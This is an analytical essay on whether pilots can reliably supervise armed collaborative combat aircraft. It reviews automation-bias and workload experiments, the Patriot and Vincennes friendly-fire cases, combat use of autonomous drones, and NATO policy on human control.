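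That advantage may not be reliable. In *Operator Scheduling Strategies in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, Cummings and Mitchell report that Ruff and other colleagues found no difference in a follow-up experiment in 2004. Cummings and Mitchell also point out that both experiments applied one level of automation to everything the drones did. The results therefore can't show whether approval helped people judge targets or only manage routes.

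In their own experiment, Cummings and Mitchell kept the automation of flying and navigation constant and varied only the help people had with scheduling and firing. Twelve students and military personnel each supervised four drones attacking air defences. Nine armed and fired every weapon themselves, using a text table, a coloured timeline, or a timeline with suggested schedule changes. For the other three, the software armed and fired the weapons, but participants had up to 30 seconds to veto each action. Everyone completed two half-hour sessions, a quiet one with 7 unexpected events and a busy one with 13.

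Participants occasionally received a text message saying that commanders had cancelled a target, and an attentive supervisor would then prevent the attack. Each participant nominally had two chances to hit a cancelled target in the quiet session and three in the busy one. Participants destroyed one cancelled target in the quiet sessions and seven in the busy ones, or about 4% and 19% of the nominal chances. The true rates could be higher, because some participants may never have got a drone to the cancelled target.

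The people with a veto destroyed more cancelled targets than those with either timeline, which Cummings and Mitchell interpret as a sign of automation bias, but with only three people using each version, the difference was not statistically significant. The people with the text table also made more of these mistakes, even though they fired every weapon themselves, so a poor display may do as much harm as a veto. The veto group had less to do and scored best on questions about what was happening, but was no better than the others at predicting what would happen next. A supervisor needs to make such predictions to stop a wrong attack, because the shot is still some seconds away.

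### How many aircraft one person can supervise

In 2007 Mary Cummings and Stephanie Guerlain tested 42 US Navy personnel, who redirected simulated missiles in flight to urgent new targets while doing other tasks. They supervised 8, 12 or 16 missiles. With 16, they did significantly worse on three measures of performance and lost track of the situation. Cummings and Guerlain proposed that performance drops sharply once an operator is busy more than 70% of the time.

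If that threshold applied to a pilot who needs 15 seconds per decision, the pilot could handle 2.8 targets a minute. Three ACPs that each raised one target a minute, as in the earlier example, would be too many. The operators in the experiment sat at a desk and redirected missiles that flew themselves. They did not have to identify an unknown aircraft or fly one of their own, so the experiment is not evidence that a pilot could manage 12 CCAs.

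Simple estimates of how many drones one person can supervise divide the available time by the time each decision takes. In *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* (2008), Cummings and Mitchell also counted the time drones spend waiting for the supervisor. A drone may wait while the supervisor works out what it needs, while the supervisor deals with another drone, or because the supervisor hasn't noticed that it needs attention. In their simulation, including these waits cut the predicted number of drones by up to 67%, and most of the delay came from supervisors not noticing that a drone needed attention.

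A veto arrangement should avoid most of the waiting, since the software carries on by itself. Even so, lost awareness of the situation cut predicted capacity by 36%. If a pilot were expected to manage eight aircraft, that cut would leave about five, and a 67% cut would leave fewer than three. These are model predictions, but they suggest that planners who count only decision time will be too optimistic about the proposed ratios of three to eight CCAs per fighter.

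Overloaded people also change how they work. In the busy sessions of the four-drone experiment, one participant concentrated on two drones at a time and missed three targets. Another tried to supervise all four, left one circling for nearly five minutes without noticing, and missed six. Neglecting some aircraft was better for completing the mission, but if those aircraft had been authorized to attack unless vetoed, they would have attacked without supervision.

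### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output and overlook evidence against it. It leads to errors of commission, such as a pilot approving an attack on an airliner because the software has labelled it hostile, and errors of omission, such as a pilot failing to notice an airliner because no alert sounded.

Errors of commission can arise because people stop checking other information, because they check it but dismiss whatever contradicts the machine, or because they look at the contradictory information without taking it in. An air force therefore cannot assume that a pilot who had the right display open understood what it showed.

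*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023; published in a journal in 2024) reports the largest relevant experiment. About 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, Britain, France, Russia and China, judged whether pictures showed friendly or enemy aircraft. They could tell them apart by the taper of the wings and the shapes of the wing tips and tail, though some of these features were partly or completely hidden. After five practice rounds, each person made ten identifications, with 7 or 10 seconds for each.

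People gave an answer, usually received advice from what they believed was an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could then change their answer. The instructions described the adviser as either extensively tested and trained or still in testing and training. The researchers chose at random whether the advice was right.

People changed their answers in 23% of the rounds with advice. Since right and wrong advice were equally likely, the adviser should have disagreed with them in about half of those rounds. If all the changes came after disagreements, people changed their answers in about 46% of disagreements. They were more likely to change when the instructions described the adviser as well tested, although that description was unrelated to how often the advice was right.

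Knowing a little about AI seemed to make people more willing to follow it. The predicted chance of people changing their answer after AI advice was 20% for those with the least knowledge and experience of AI, 25% for those with somewhat more, and 16% for those with the most. People who got every practice answer wrong changed their answer more than 25% of the time after AI advice, compared with 18% of the time for those who got every one right.

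Some of this switching was reasonable rather than biased. Participants averaged 2.65 correct answers out of five in practice, or 53%, when guessing would give 50%, so they had good reason to listen to an adviser who claimed extensive training. The experiment is therefore better evidence about unskilled supervisors than about pilots who can recognise aircraft.

Colin Holbrook and colleagues found people even more willing to defer to a machine in two experiments published in 2024. Participants saw ambiguous images, judged whether they showed enemies or civilians, and decided whether to kill. A robot then agreed or disagreed at random. When it disagreed, participants usually reversed their decisions, which substantially reduced their accuracy. A person with the power to overrule the robot would therefore not have protected the civilians in those images.

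Military training may make people less likely to change their answers after advice. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin (2026) gave the aircraft task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, in May 2025. They compared them with 702 people from the earlier survey who were no older than 25 and had attended university. The paper's summary tables show that cadets changed 14% of their answers after advice and the civilians 23%. The text gives lower rates, 6.5% and 11.6%, and doesn't explain the difference. In both sets of figures, cadets changed their answers roughly 40% less often.

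Kahn and colleagues suggest that cadets' education in AI and in military decisions made them better judges of when to trust AI, but acknowledge that they can't prove this. A simpler explanation is that the cadets were more skilled at the task. They got 77% of the practice answers right, compared with 52% for the civilians, and Horowitz and Kahn had already found that more skilled people switch answers less. The cadets were also volunteers, fewer than half of the 529 invited, and the civilians had taken the survey three years earlier.

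Cadets switched almost twice as often when the adviser was described as well tested (8.5% against 4.6%), but whether the adviser was an AI or a human made little difference. Kahn and colleagues see this as well-calibrated trust. Trusting a tested system more is sensible, but the result is less reassuring than they suggest, because the cadets had only a description to go on, and in the experiment it was unrelated to whether the advice was right. Pilots who rely on an air force's assurance that its software is well tested would be just as vulnerable if the tests had missed something.

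Better software can worsen automation bias, because supervisors have little reason to doubt a system that has been right many times before. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, who found that people made significantly more automation-bias errors when a system was constantly accurate than when its accuracy varied.

People can also trust a machine too little, which researchers call algorithm aversion. Kahn and colleagues give the example of the USS Vincennes, whose crew, they write, rejected the combat system's correct identification of the Iranian airliner. A CCA supervisor could make equivalent mistakes by vetoing a justified attack or ordering one the software had rightly withheld.

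### Attention and mode errors

A supervisor may also miss an error because they aren't paying attention when it happens. Cowen and Williams say complacency grows during long stable periods with few important decisions, and with monotony, fatigue and boredom. A patrol could involve hours with few important decisions before an attack that gives the supervisor a minute or less to object.

At the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, participants in a long, quiet simulated mission with several uncrewed vehicles paid less attention as the hours passed. The best performers coped by concentrating extremely hard or by switching between tasks to stay engaged. Some participants did better than people in a busier experiment, and others did worse. A fighter pilot is less likely to be bored than a controller on the ground, but may be looking at something else when the notice arrives.

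The pilot then has to regain situational awareness, an understanding of what is happening and what is likely to happen next. This takes time even for a simple change of view. *Human Supervision of Multiple Autonomous Vehicles* (Ruff and Calhoun, 2013) summarises US Air Force research on a display that helps people switch between two drones' cameras. The display zoomed out from the first drone's view, showed the wider area from above, and zoomed in on the second drone's view. This helped people decide where to point the second camera, and the results suggested letting them control the wide view themselves. The fully automatic version took 7.5 seconds, which is a small part of the 67-second window in the earlier example but nearly half of the 17-second one.

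In another experiment in the same programme, people assigned tasks to drones and then rerouted them. They worked faster when both jobs had a similar level of automation than when one was highly automated and the other was not. A follow-up with a heavier workload pointed to "mode errors", in which people act on a false belief about how the automation is set up.

Mode errors could be deadly if a CCA switched during a mission between needing the pilot's approval to fire and firing unless the pilot vetoed it. For example, its orders might require approval to shoot at fighters but allow it to shoot at drones unless the pilot objected. A pilot who didn't want it to shoot at a drone, but thought it was waiting for permission, would stay silent, and the aircraft would fire. Keeping one rule for the whole flight would be safer, though less suited to each kind of target.

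### Remedies and their results

Designers have tried to help supervisors by predicting when they will be busy. In Cummings and Mitchell's experiment, the timeline with suggestions highlighted upcoming busy periods and recommended ways to spread out the work. People using it performed worst in the busy session. They concentrated on future conflicts, including unlikely ones, and kept asking to postpone attacks, which added to their work. The timeline without predictions was more useful.

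Another idea is adaptive automation, which does more of the work as demands on the operator increase and less as they fall. *What to Automate* (2013) compared driving automation with spoken or other audible alerts. It found that adaptation reduced workload for people who had the alerts but increased it for those with driving automation. Driving differs from air combat, but the result suggests that more help at busy moments may not always reduce workload. Adaptation could also cause mode errors if pilots lost track of how much the aircraft was doing.

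Designers could also have the software explain its output. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2025 review by Romeo and Conti, who found that the most effective designs make people examine the machine's output critically and verify it independently. Explanations that were too simple or took too much mental effort could increase misplaced trust, especially among people who knew little about AI. An explanation such as "hostile, 97%" might therefore mislead a CCA pilot more than a direct view of the radar track and the aircraft's transmissions would.

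Checking an automated aid's advice also takes time. Ruff and Calhoun describe an early experiment in which people supervised one or three drones with three levels of automation for choosing routes. They took longer at the high level because they were checking the advice of an imperfect aid. A good supervisor should do this, but it reduces the time saving that led the force to automate the task.

Cowen and Williams recommend recurring practice with simulated critical events, and displays that make the operator criticise a plan and consider alternatives. They test neither idea. The finding about constantly accurate systems makes practice seem promising. If trainers regularly inserted wrong labels into simulator missions, pilots would experience errors they might otherwise first meet in combat. Trainers would have to keep the errors fairly rare, since pilots who saw too many might start vetoing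 good attacks.

Another possibility is to ask the pilot to identify the target before showing the software's label. Horowitz and Kahn's participants worked in that order, and many still changed their minds, so this is not a complete solution. It does give the pilot an opinion to compare with the label, but it would also take time that a pilot with several targets does not have.

### From volunteers to fighter pilots

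As of early December 2026, no public experiment appears to have measured how often fighter pilots directing several armed collaborative combat aircraft (CCAs) would stop a wrong attack. Fighter pilots have helped develop displays for managing swarms, but a pilot's opinion of a display is weak evidence of which errors the display will cause pilots to miss.

Pilots should do better than the volunteers in some respects. They know what aircraft look like, can often compare the CCA's report with their own radar, and train for years, whereas Cummings and Mitchell's participants had at most two hours of training. But unlike the volunteers, pilots also have to fly a fighter and may be under fire.

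The error rate in these experiments is also unrealistically high. Half of the advice in the aircraft task was wrong, but an air force would presumably field software that erred far less often. A pilot might then supervise hundreds of correct attacks before one mistake, and Lyell and Coiera's finding suggests that this pilot would be less likely to catch it. Researchers may prefer tasks with frequent mistakes because observing each rare one would take many hours of simulator time.

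### Restoring approval or relying less on the supervisor

Some people who accept that supervision is weak want to restore human approval of each attack, and Cowen and Williams want this wherever time allows. Direct comparisons of approval and supervision give them only modest support. One small experiment favoured approval, a follow-up found no difference, and the results on cancelled targets were inconclusive.

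A stronger reason to require approval is that no attack happens if the operator does not respond. This would protect against inattention, as with the participant who left a drone circling, but much less against automation bias. A pilot who believes a wrong label will approve an attack as readily as they would let one proceed.

Research for NATO points toward relying less on live supervision. *Context Appropriate Human Involvement Across the AI System Lifecycle*, by Boardman and McNeish of Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, builds on four years of work by a NATO research group on human control. The paper does not represent government policy. Boardman and McNeish use "on the loop" in the usual sense, but think the idea of a loop oversimplifies how people control AI.

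The NATO research divides control into six matters of degree:

- How freely the person can choose among the possible actions.
- How far the person can change what the system does, either live or by setting limits beforehand.
- Whether there is time to decide and intervene.
- How well the person understands the situation.
- How well the person understands the system's state and the reasons for its advice.
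- How well the person can predict what the system will do.

A veto button provides only part of the second item. Boardman and McNeish use the term "nominal human control" for the position of an operator who is there mainly to satisfy policy or absorb blame, as in Elish's moral crumple zone.

Boardman and McNeish say that where live supervision is infeasible, commanders may have to exercise control in advance by limiting the mission and setting conditions for abandoning the attack. They acknowledge that this requires people to anticipate moral, ethical and legal complications before the mission. People could fail to anticipate complications such as the launcher beside the houses.

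The experiments support planning for a supervisor who will miss errors, but not removing one who can catch some. Suppose, for illustration, that software proposes 10 wrong attacks per 1,000 and a supervisor stops 60% of them, leaving 4. Engineers then reduce the software's errors to 2 per 1,000, but the supervisor becomes complacent and stops only 20%, leaving 1.6. The improved software makes the force safer overall, even though the supervisor now prevents only 0.4 wrong attacks per 1,000 instead of 6.

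An air force could therefore decide whether an aircraft is safe enough by assuming that nobody will catch its mistakes, and still give the pilot a veto wherever the link allows. To judge whether the veto is worth taking up pilots' attention and breaking radio silence, the air force could plant wrong targets in long simulator missions and count how many of the attacks on them its own pilots stop.

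## What happened when weapons chose targets in combat

As of early December 2026, no collaborative jet is publicly known to have killed anyone, with or without a supervisor. The Turkish Kızılelma is closest to combat use, since its first three have entered service. Its maker, Baykar, reports about 600 test and training sorties. In *Turkish Kizilelma Fighter Drone Declared Operational*, Newdick (2026) considers it unclear how far the aircraft can find, identify and attack an enemy by itself. When the MQ-28 dropped its first bomb, in a test in California, an operator had to approve the release, according to DonanımHaber's *ABD’nin otonom savaşı İHA’sı ilk kez havadan karaya bomba attı*. The American CCAs are not yet ready for operations.

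The closest evidence comes from other weapons, including ground-based missiles, a warship and small drones. These weapons differ from jets in speed, in what they attack and in how many bystanders are nearby.

### The Tornado

The Patriot is a ground-based US Army system that shoots down aircraft and ballistic missiles. John Hawley, an Army engineering psychologist who worked on it for over 35 years, writes in *Patriot Wars* (2017) that it has two modes: semi-automatic, with a person in the loop, and automatic, with a person on the loop.

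On the night of 22 March 2003, early in the invasion of Iraq, an RAF Tornado with a crew of two was returning to its base in Kuwait. According to the Ministry of Defence's summary of the British inquiry, *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), the Tornado's flight path as it began its descent matched the Patriot software's description of an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The screen at a Patriot battery showed such a missile coming straight at it. The battery sent an identification friend or foe (IFF) challenge, an electronic signal that friendly aircraft answer automatically, and received no reply. The Patriot crew had about one minute to decide whether to fire. They fired, and both airmen died.

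The inquiry found several causes:

- The software's description covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world, so it was much too broad for the threat from Iraq.
- The Tornado's IFF had a fault, probably a power failure that gave no warning in the cockpit.
- The battery could have checked a second, unencrypted IFF code, but it did not have the codes loaded.
- The planners who set the Tornado's return route had not allowed for where the Patriots were.
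- The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so it could reach its headquarters only through a neighbouring battery.

The inquiry called this last problem "autonomous" operation, meaning that the battery was working without the wider air picture, not that the software fired by itself. According to the summary, the crew launched the missile, which suggests a person was in the loop, but the summary does not specify the battery's operating mode. Hawley implies that Patriot units were generally using automatic mode at the time.

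American investigators found that the crew had followed their rules of engagement and had not been negligent, according to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). The British inquiry concluded that if the crew had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its path changed. But the Army had trained the crew to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, which encouraged automation bias.

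The crew had almost as much time as the pilot in the earlier 67-second example. They still missed the error because their only evidence, the label and the lack of an IFF reply, was misleading. A CCA supervisor with no independent view of the target would be in much the same position. But unlike the supervisor of an attritable aircraft, the crew believed they could be killed if they waited.

### The F/A-18

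After the Tornado's loss, commanders ordered Patriot batteries to keep their launchers on standby. The software could stay in automatic mode, but it could not fire until someone made a launcher ready. Commanders wanted people to take a second look at each target.

On 2 April, radar interference created a false track, which the system reported as a ballistic missile. The tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." According to Hawley, the director meant only to prepare for a possible attack, and either did not know or had forgotten that the batteries were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles. The first launcher to become ready fired. The missile's seeker searched for a ballistic missile that did not exist and found a US Navy F/A-18 instead. The pilot was killed. The Register (2004) names him as Lieutenant Nathan White, who was returning to the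 carrier USS Kitty Hawk.

This was a mode error like those in the drone experiments. The standby order seemed to put a person back in the loop, but the director did not realise that making the launchers ready amounted to approving the attack. Operators could still have aborted the missile in flight, and an Army board recommended reprimanding the director for not doing so. Hawley thought this unfair, because the board judged with hindsight and the crews had acted as the Army trained them to.

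A CCA could have the same kind of accident if a command such as "arm weapons" only prepared the weapons in one mode but permitted an attack in another. Designers could prevent this by making the command that permits an attack separate from every other command.

### The American findings

The Patriot also did well at its main job, stopping ballistic missiles. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, found that Patriots engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they defended. Eight engagements clearly succeeded and the ninth probably did. In *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (2007), Hawley counts 11 engagements by American units, two of which (18%) hit friendly aircraft. With so few engagements, the underlying rate could have been anywhere from about 2% to 52%.

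The board identified three broad weaknesses. The encrypted IFF performed very poorly, as it had in many exercises. Air defence systems did not share enough information, which could leave a Patriot battery "very much alone". The operating procedure was largely automatic and operators were trained to trust it, which suited a heavy missile attack but not airspace full of friendly aircraft. The board recommended giving operators more oversight and control.

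It also counted a third friendly-fire incident, in which an American pilot mistook a Patriot battery for an enemy missile site and fired on it. Bringing people back into the decision would therefore not have prevented every mistake.

Hawley traces the problem to choices the Army made years earlier. Operational tests had shown that the software sometimes misclassified targets, but developers did not fully fix this, and operator training did not include the warnings. He had warned against relying on automatic mode in an unpublished 1992 paper. After the war, a general asked his laboratory how to keep operators vigilant through almost 24 hours of boredom followed by one minute of panic. Hawley later came to believe that it is in many respects unreasonable to expect people to supervise a complex automated system reliably, and that a poorly trained crew makes such a system fully automatic in practice.

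After the F/A-18's loss, the US Air Force barred the batteries from firing without its specific approval, even in self-defence. The Patriots did not fire again in that campaign. Hawley points out that this was partly luck, because no more ballistic missiles came. If they had, there would often have been too little time to get approval.

### Why friendly traffic matters

The Patriot's errors were rare compared with the number of friendly flights, but common compared with the number of enemy missiles. Suppose that 20 hostile aircraft and 200 friendly or neutral ones are in the same area. The software correctly labels 99% of the hostile aircraft and wrongly labels 1% of the others as hostile. If an ACP attacks everything labelled hostile, it will on average engage:

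20 × 0.99 = 19.8 hostile aircraft

200 × 0.01 = 2 friendly or neutral aircraft

About 2 of every 22 engagements, or 9%, are therefore against the wrong aircraft, even though the software is right 99% of the time. The result depends heavily on traffic and false alarms:

| Friendly or neutral aircraft | False-alarm rate | Hostile aircraft engaged | Wrong aircraft engaged | Share of engagements that are wrong |
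|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1% | 19.8 | 0.2 | 1% |
| 200 | 1% | 19.8 | 2 | 9% |
| 200 | 0.1% | 19.8 | 0.2 | 1% |
| 2,000 | 1% | 19.8 | 20 | 50% |

Improving detection from 99% to 100% would barely change these shares. Removing 90% of the other traffic from the airspace would have the same effect as cutting the false-alarm rate by 90%. A supervisor who stopped 60% of the wrong attacks would reduce them from 2 to 0.8. CCAs also add to the traffic. If 25 fighters each brought four, there would be 100 more friendly aircraft to mislabel.

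The proportions in Iraq were far more extreme. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, and Patriots had nine missiles to engage, a ratio that the Defense Science Board gives as roughly 4,000 to 1. Patriots shot down a friendly aircraft only about once in every 20,500 sorties, but this was enough to make 18% of their engagements wrong. Reducing that share to 1% would have required fewer than one such mistake in about 450,000 sorties. By the standard used earlier for flight tests, showing that software was this reliable would take about 1.35 million encounters without an error.

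This comparison is rough because some aircraft never came near a Patriot while others passed several. Mistakes also aren't independent, since one faulty IFF unit can make the same aircraft look hostile to every battery it passes. But the comparison still suggests that an error rate measured over an empty test range is a poor guide to how often a CCA would attack the wrong aircraft in a crowded sky.

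### USS Vincennes

In the Vincennes case, people identified the target and ordered the attack. On 3 July 1988, the American cruiser was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport the Iranian military also used. Some of the cruiser's crew mistook the Airbus for an F-14 fighter. One operator had picked up a military transponder code, probably from another aircraft at the airport. Crew members then reported that the airliner was descending toward the ship. The airliner did not answer radio warnings. About seven minutes after take-off, the captain ordered two missiles fired, and all 290 people aboard the airliner died.

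The US Navy's investigation found that the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly recorded the aircraft as climbing and transmitting a civilian code. A simple program that held fire on any climbing aircraft with a civilian code would have spared it, but an enemy could easily deceive such a program.

The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado believed a wrong label, while the Vincennes crew misread correct data. Requiring a person's approval does not protect against either mistake if that person is frightened or badly informed. However, the Vincennes case does not show that software would do better overall, because a single accident cannot establish an error rate for people or software. The case is most relevant to a CCA defending a crewed aircraft, when the supervisor, like the Vincennes crew, may fear an imminent attack.

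### Harpy and other radar hunters

For decades, some weapons have chosen individual targets without a supervisor. The Harpy, which Israel Aerospace Industries has sold since the 1990s, is a small propeller-driven drone with a warhead. Before launch, people choose a search area and the kinds of radar signal to look for. The Harpy then circles until it detects a matching signal and dives on the source. Nobody approves the attack on that particular radar, so the person is out of the loop.

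Public evidence about the Harpy's results in combat is thin. The UN Panel of Experts on Libya (2021) identified a Harpy in April 2020 and lists it among the arms transferred to government-aligned forces in breach of an embargo. This is evidence that the weapon reached Libya, but it doesn't show what the weapon attacked.

A CCA sent to destroy air defences could work in much the same way. The Harpy's long service suggests that armed forces will accept such a weapon when the target is equipment with a distinctive signal. A military radar's transmissions usually identify its type more reliably than a blurred picture would. But the signal does not show who owns the radar. Russia and Ukraine both use S-300 air defence systems, as do NATO members Greece and Bulgaria. The signal also does not show whether the radar is beside a block of flats.

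The Harpy is much weaker evidence about hunting enemy fighters. A ground radar often stays in one place for hours, but a fighter moves fast among other aircraft and can turn its radar off and rely on other sensors.

### The Kargu-2 in Libya

The same UN panel set off a debate about whether an autonomous weapon had killed people for the first time. In 2020, Libyan government forces with Turkish support drove back troops loyal to the commander Khalifa Haftar. The panel wrote that drones "or the lethal autonomous weapons systems such as the STM Kargu-2" had hunted down his retreating troops and supply convoys. The Kargu-2 is a Turkish quadcopter that carries an explosive charge. The panel said these weapons "were programmed to attack targets without requiring data connectivity" with an operator, and called this "fire, forget and find".

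The word "or" means that piloted drones, autonomous weapons or both may have attacked the convoys and troops. The panel did not attribute any particular death to a Kargu-2. Its account also leaves open whether any Kargu-2 attacked in autonomous mode or whether people had already picked the targets. The manufacturer, STM, denied that the drone could strike autonomously, according to Shephard Media's *Turkish drone maker denies autonomous strike capability*.

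Hitoshi Nasu, a law professor, argues in the Lieber Institute's *The Kargu-2 Autonomous Attack Drone* (2021) that the question to ask is whether the drone could recognise wounded or surrendering soldiers, not whether this was the first such killing. The ability to recognise them is especially important in an attack on retreating troops. Like Schmitt and Thurnher, he thinks commanders could meet many of their legal duties by using such a weapon only where they expect no civilians. Wounded soldiers could still be in those areas, however.

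The Libyan case can show very little about jets. A quadcopter uses a camera to find people and vehicles at short range, while a CCA would mostly use radar tracks to classify other aircraft many kilometres away. The panel also did not prove that a Kargu-2 chose its own target, and it reported no error rate.

### Drones in Ukraine that finish a chosen attack

In Ukraine, jamming has made it common for drones to finish an attack without a pilot's help. The Kyiv Independent describes how this works on small "first-person view" (FPV) drones, which pilots steer by video. The pilot clicks an object on the screen, such as a bunker or a missile launcher, while the video link still works. Software then keeps the object in view and steers the drone toward it, even if jamming cuts the link.

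The software homes in on a target that a person chose. This is equivalent to the lost-link instruction to continue against approved targets, and under the American directive the drone would be semi-autonomous, but news reports often call such drones autonomous. CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* notes that Ukraine has no formal definition of the term and that its military uses "autonomous" interchangeably with "unmanned".

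According to CSIS figures in The Decoder's *Ukraine captures a Russian position using only drones and ground robots*, this guidance raised FPV hit rates from 10–20% to 70–80%, so one or two drones could often do what had taken eight or nine. The figures come from interviews with soldiers and manufacturers, not a controlled trial, and manufacturers have a reason to overstate them. Still, the benefit must be large, since the technique has spread quickly. Breaking Defense (2025) reports that only about 10,000 of the nearly 2 million drones Ukraine ordered in 2024 definitely used AI guidance. Trench Art dates large-scale use of the technique to 2025 on FPVs and 2026 on longer-range fixed-wing drones.

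For CCAs, this is good evidence that an air force can overcome much of the effect of jamming without letting software choose targets. The main difference between these drones and CCAs is the time between approval and impact. Breaking Defense reports that the drones fly the last 100 to 1,000 metres autonomously, which takes 4 to 40 seconds at 25 metres per second and leaves little time for the situation to change. A jet flying 60 km to an approved target at 300 metres per second would take over three minutes, so the approval of a moving target would be much less reliable by the time the jet attacked.

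### Reports of drones choosing their own targets

Until 2026, analysts generally found that people still chose the targets in Ukraine. The Institute for the Study of War made this assessment in June 2025 in *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet*. In Euromaidan Press' *Killer robots don’t exist yet but Ukraine and Russia are getting closer*, an analyst said that an operator still had to choose the target before a Russian drone could pursue it.

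Some long-range Ukrainian drones are harder to classify. *How Ukraine is integrating AI into its long range drone strike system* (Euromaidan Press, June 2026) reported a ministry's description of drones that switch to autonomous control for the final approach and use AI to identify military equipment. The software chooses the target if it picks the best of several vehicles at an airfield, but not if it is looking for the launcher that planners selected.

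Two reports from the summer of 2026 describe software clearly choosing targets. The first concerns a Ukrainian test near Chasiv Yar in mid-2024. Alexander Kokhanovskyy, who heads a Ukrainian drone company, told New Scientist that ten quadcopters flew to the front and switched to a "Terminator" mode, meant to find and attack anything in a set area. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) reports that the drones cut their communications first and that the Ukrainian government has not confirmed the test.

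The evidence for the deaths is indirect. According to the Ukrainian news agency UNIAN, piloted drones sent to check the results found "a couple" of dead Russian soldiers, and the testers concluded that the autonomous drones had killed them. That is plausible, but soldiers were dying near Chasiv Yar from many other causes. Kokhanovskyy also has an interest in the claim, because he wants Ukraine to relax its ban on fully autonomous final targeting. Even if the claim is accurate, two deaths from ten drones do not show how well the software would have recognised a medic or a friendly patrol.

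The second report has better physical evidence. On 6 July 2026 a small Russian winged drone killed three civilians near a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026) summarises a New York Times investigation that drew on Ukrainian officers, drone experts and specialists who examined the wreckage. They concluded that Russian operators had sent the drone toward the station and that its software picked the exact target on arrival. International Business Times' *Russian Drone Guided Entirely by AI Killed Three Ukrainians* adds that the target was most likely the station's propane tanks, which the software had learned to recognise. The drone carried an Nvidia minicomputer and, like others recovered in the region, had no communication antennas.

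Without an antenna, the drone could not have received an order to stop, so nobody was on the loop. This alone does not prove that the software chose the target, because a drone with no link could also have been homing on a stored picture of one particular tank. The investigators say that further forensic work confirmed full autonomy. Their findings are the strongest public evidence so far of a human-out-of-the-loop lethal attack, but most of the evidence comes from one side in the war and would be stronger if an outside body confirmed it.

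Tu.no's *Russland tester fullstendig KI-styrte angrepsdroner, mener Ukraina* (2026) reports that the drone crashed into a wall and that its debris killed the three people, so the deaths are not clear evidence of a recognition error. The software may have recognised the tanks correctly and the drone then failed to reach them. Hitting them might have killed more people. People made the more serious decision when they sent an explosive drone to a petrol station in a city with no means of calling it off if civilians were there.

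A CCA attacking ground targets in a town could cause the same kind of harm with a much larger weapon. The strike is less relevant to combat between aircraft over the sea, where there are fewer bystanders but friend and foe are harder to tell apart. Kokhanovskyy's next project is closer to air combat. According to *Украински AI*, a Bulgarian account of the New Scientist report, he is building a battery of 64 autonomous interceptor drones that "for now" will need a person only for the final stage.

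## What it would mean for NATO

Allied fighters already shoot down drones that enter NATO airspace. In September 2026 an Italian jet destroyed a suspected Russian drone over Lithuania, as Harper reports in *USAFE boss shares ‘vignettes’ for CCA drone employment in Europe* (2026). Lieutenant General Jason Hinds, who commands US Air Forces in Europe and NATO's Allied Air Command, wants CCAs to take over some of this work. He told reporters that stopping an attack drone or a cruise missile does not always require a human in a cockpit. NATO has no public rule on whether a person must approve each shot, and agreeing on one will be harder for 32 governments than for a single air force.

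### NATO's documents

In October 2021 NATO adopted six Principles of Responsible Use for military AI: lawfulness, responsibility and accountability, explainability and traceability, reliability, governability, and bias mitigation. Governability, which matters most for an armed ACP, calls for appropriate interaction between people and machines and for the ability to disengage or deactivate a system that behaves in unintended ways. The principle doesn't specify who must be able to do this or how quickly. An aircraft that disabled its own weapons after leaving its assigned area could arguably comply even if no person was supervising it.

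JAPCC's July 2026 paper lists "human oversight" among these principles, but none of the six has that name. A reader relying on this summary might think the allies had promised to supervise every attack.

After the principles, NATO issued its Autonomy Guidelines for Practitioners in December 2023. Anderson describes the guidelines as a common vocabulary and a practical list of things to consider as machines do more by themselves. The guidelines can't authorize anyone to fire, and a shared vocabulary takes time to spread. Anderson's article itself uses "on the loop" in a different sense from the usual one.

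Anderson calls for NATO to prepare for out-of-the-loop warfare but leaves open the main decision, which is when an ACP may attack unsupervised and who in NATO could permit it. NATO sets its members' requirements in four-year cycles, and he warns that it might still be defining what it wants from ACPs when other countries have them ready for operations. He proposes teams of 10 to 15 people who would develop prototypes in one or two years. This would deliver aircraft sooner, but it would not help parliaments and ministries agree on how to use them.

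JAPCC's paper is more cautious than Anderson's article. It mentions only in-the-loop and on-the-loop arrangements, calls for the alliance to "define and enforce" meaningful human control, and leaves engagement authority for later work. However, JAPCC wants ACPs to keep functioning after an enemy cuts their command links. An on-the-loop aircraft without a link has no supervisor, so these aims conflict unless "functioning" excludes choosing new targets. A disconnected ACP could still jam radars, search, or fly on to a target a person approved earlier. JAPCC doesn't specify which of these it means.

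The choice would matter most in JAPCC's scenario of a Russian offensive against the Baltic states. ACPs help crewed fighters break through the air defences of Kaliningrad, the Russian territory between Poland and Lithuania, and commanders accept heavy ACP losses at first to spare crews. Suppose, for illustration, that 60 ACPs attack. Half have fixed targets that people chose before take-off, and half are looking for mobile launchers. If half of each group lose their links, and disconnected ACPs may attack only approved targets, 15 of the 60 will not attack. That is a serious loss of firepower, but 30 would not attack if every disconnected ACP had to hold its fire.

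Hinds signed the paper's foreword as JAPCC's director, and he also heads the command that would direct such an operation. The paper is therefore good evidence of what senior air officers consider unsettled, but JAPCC does not speak for NATO, and the paper does not commit any government.

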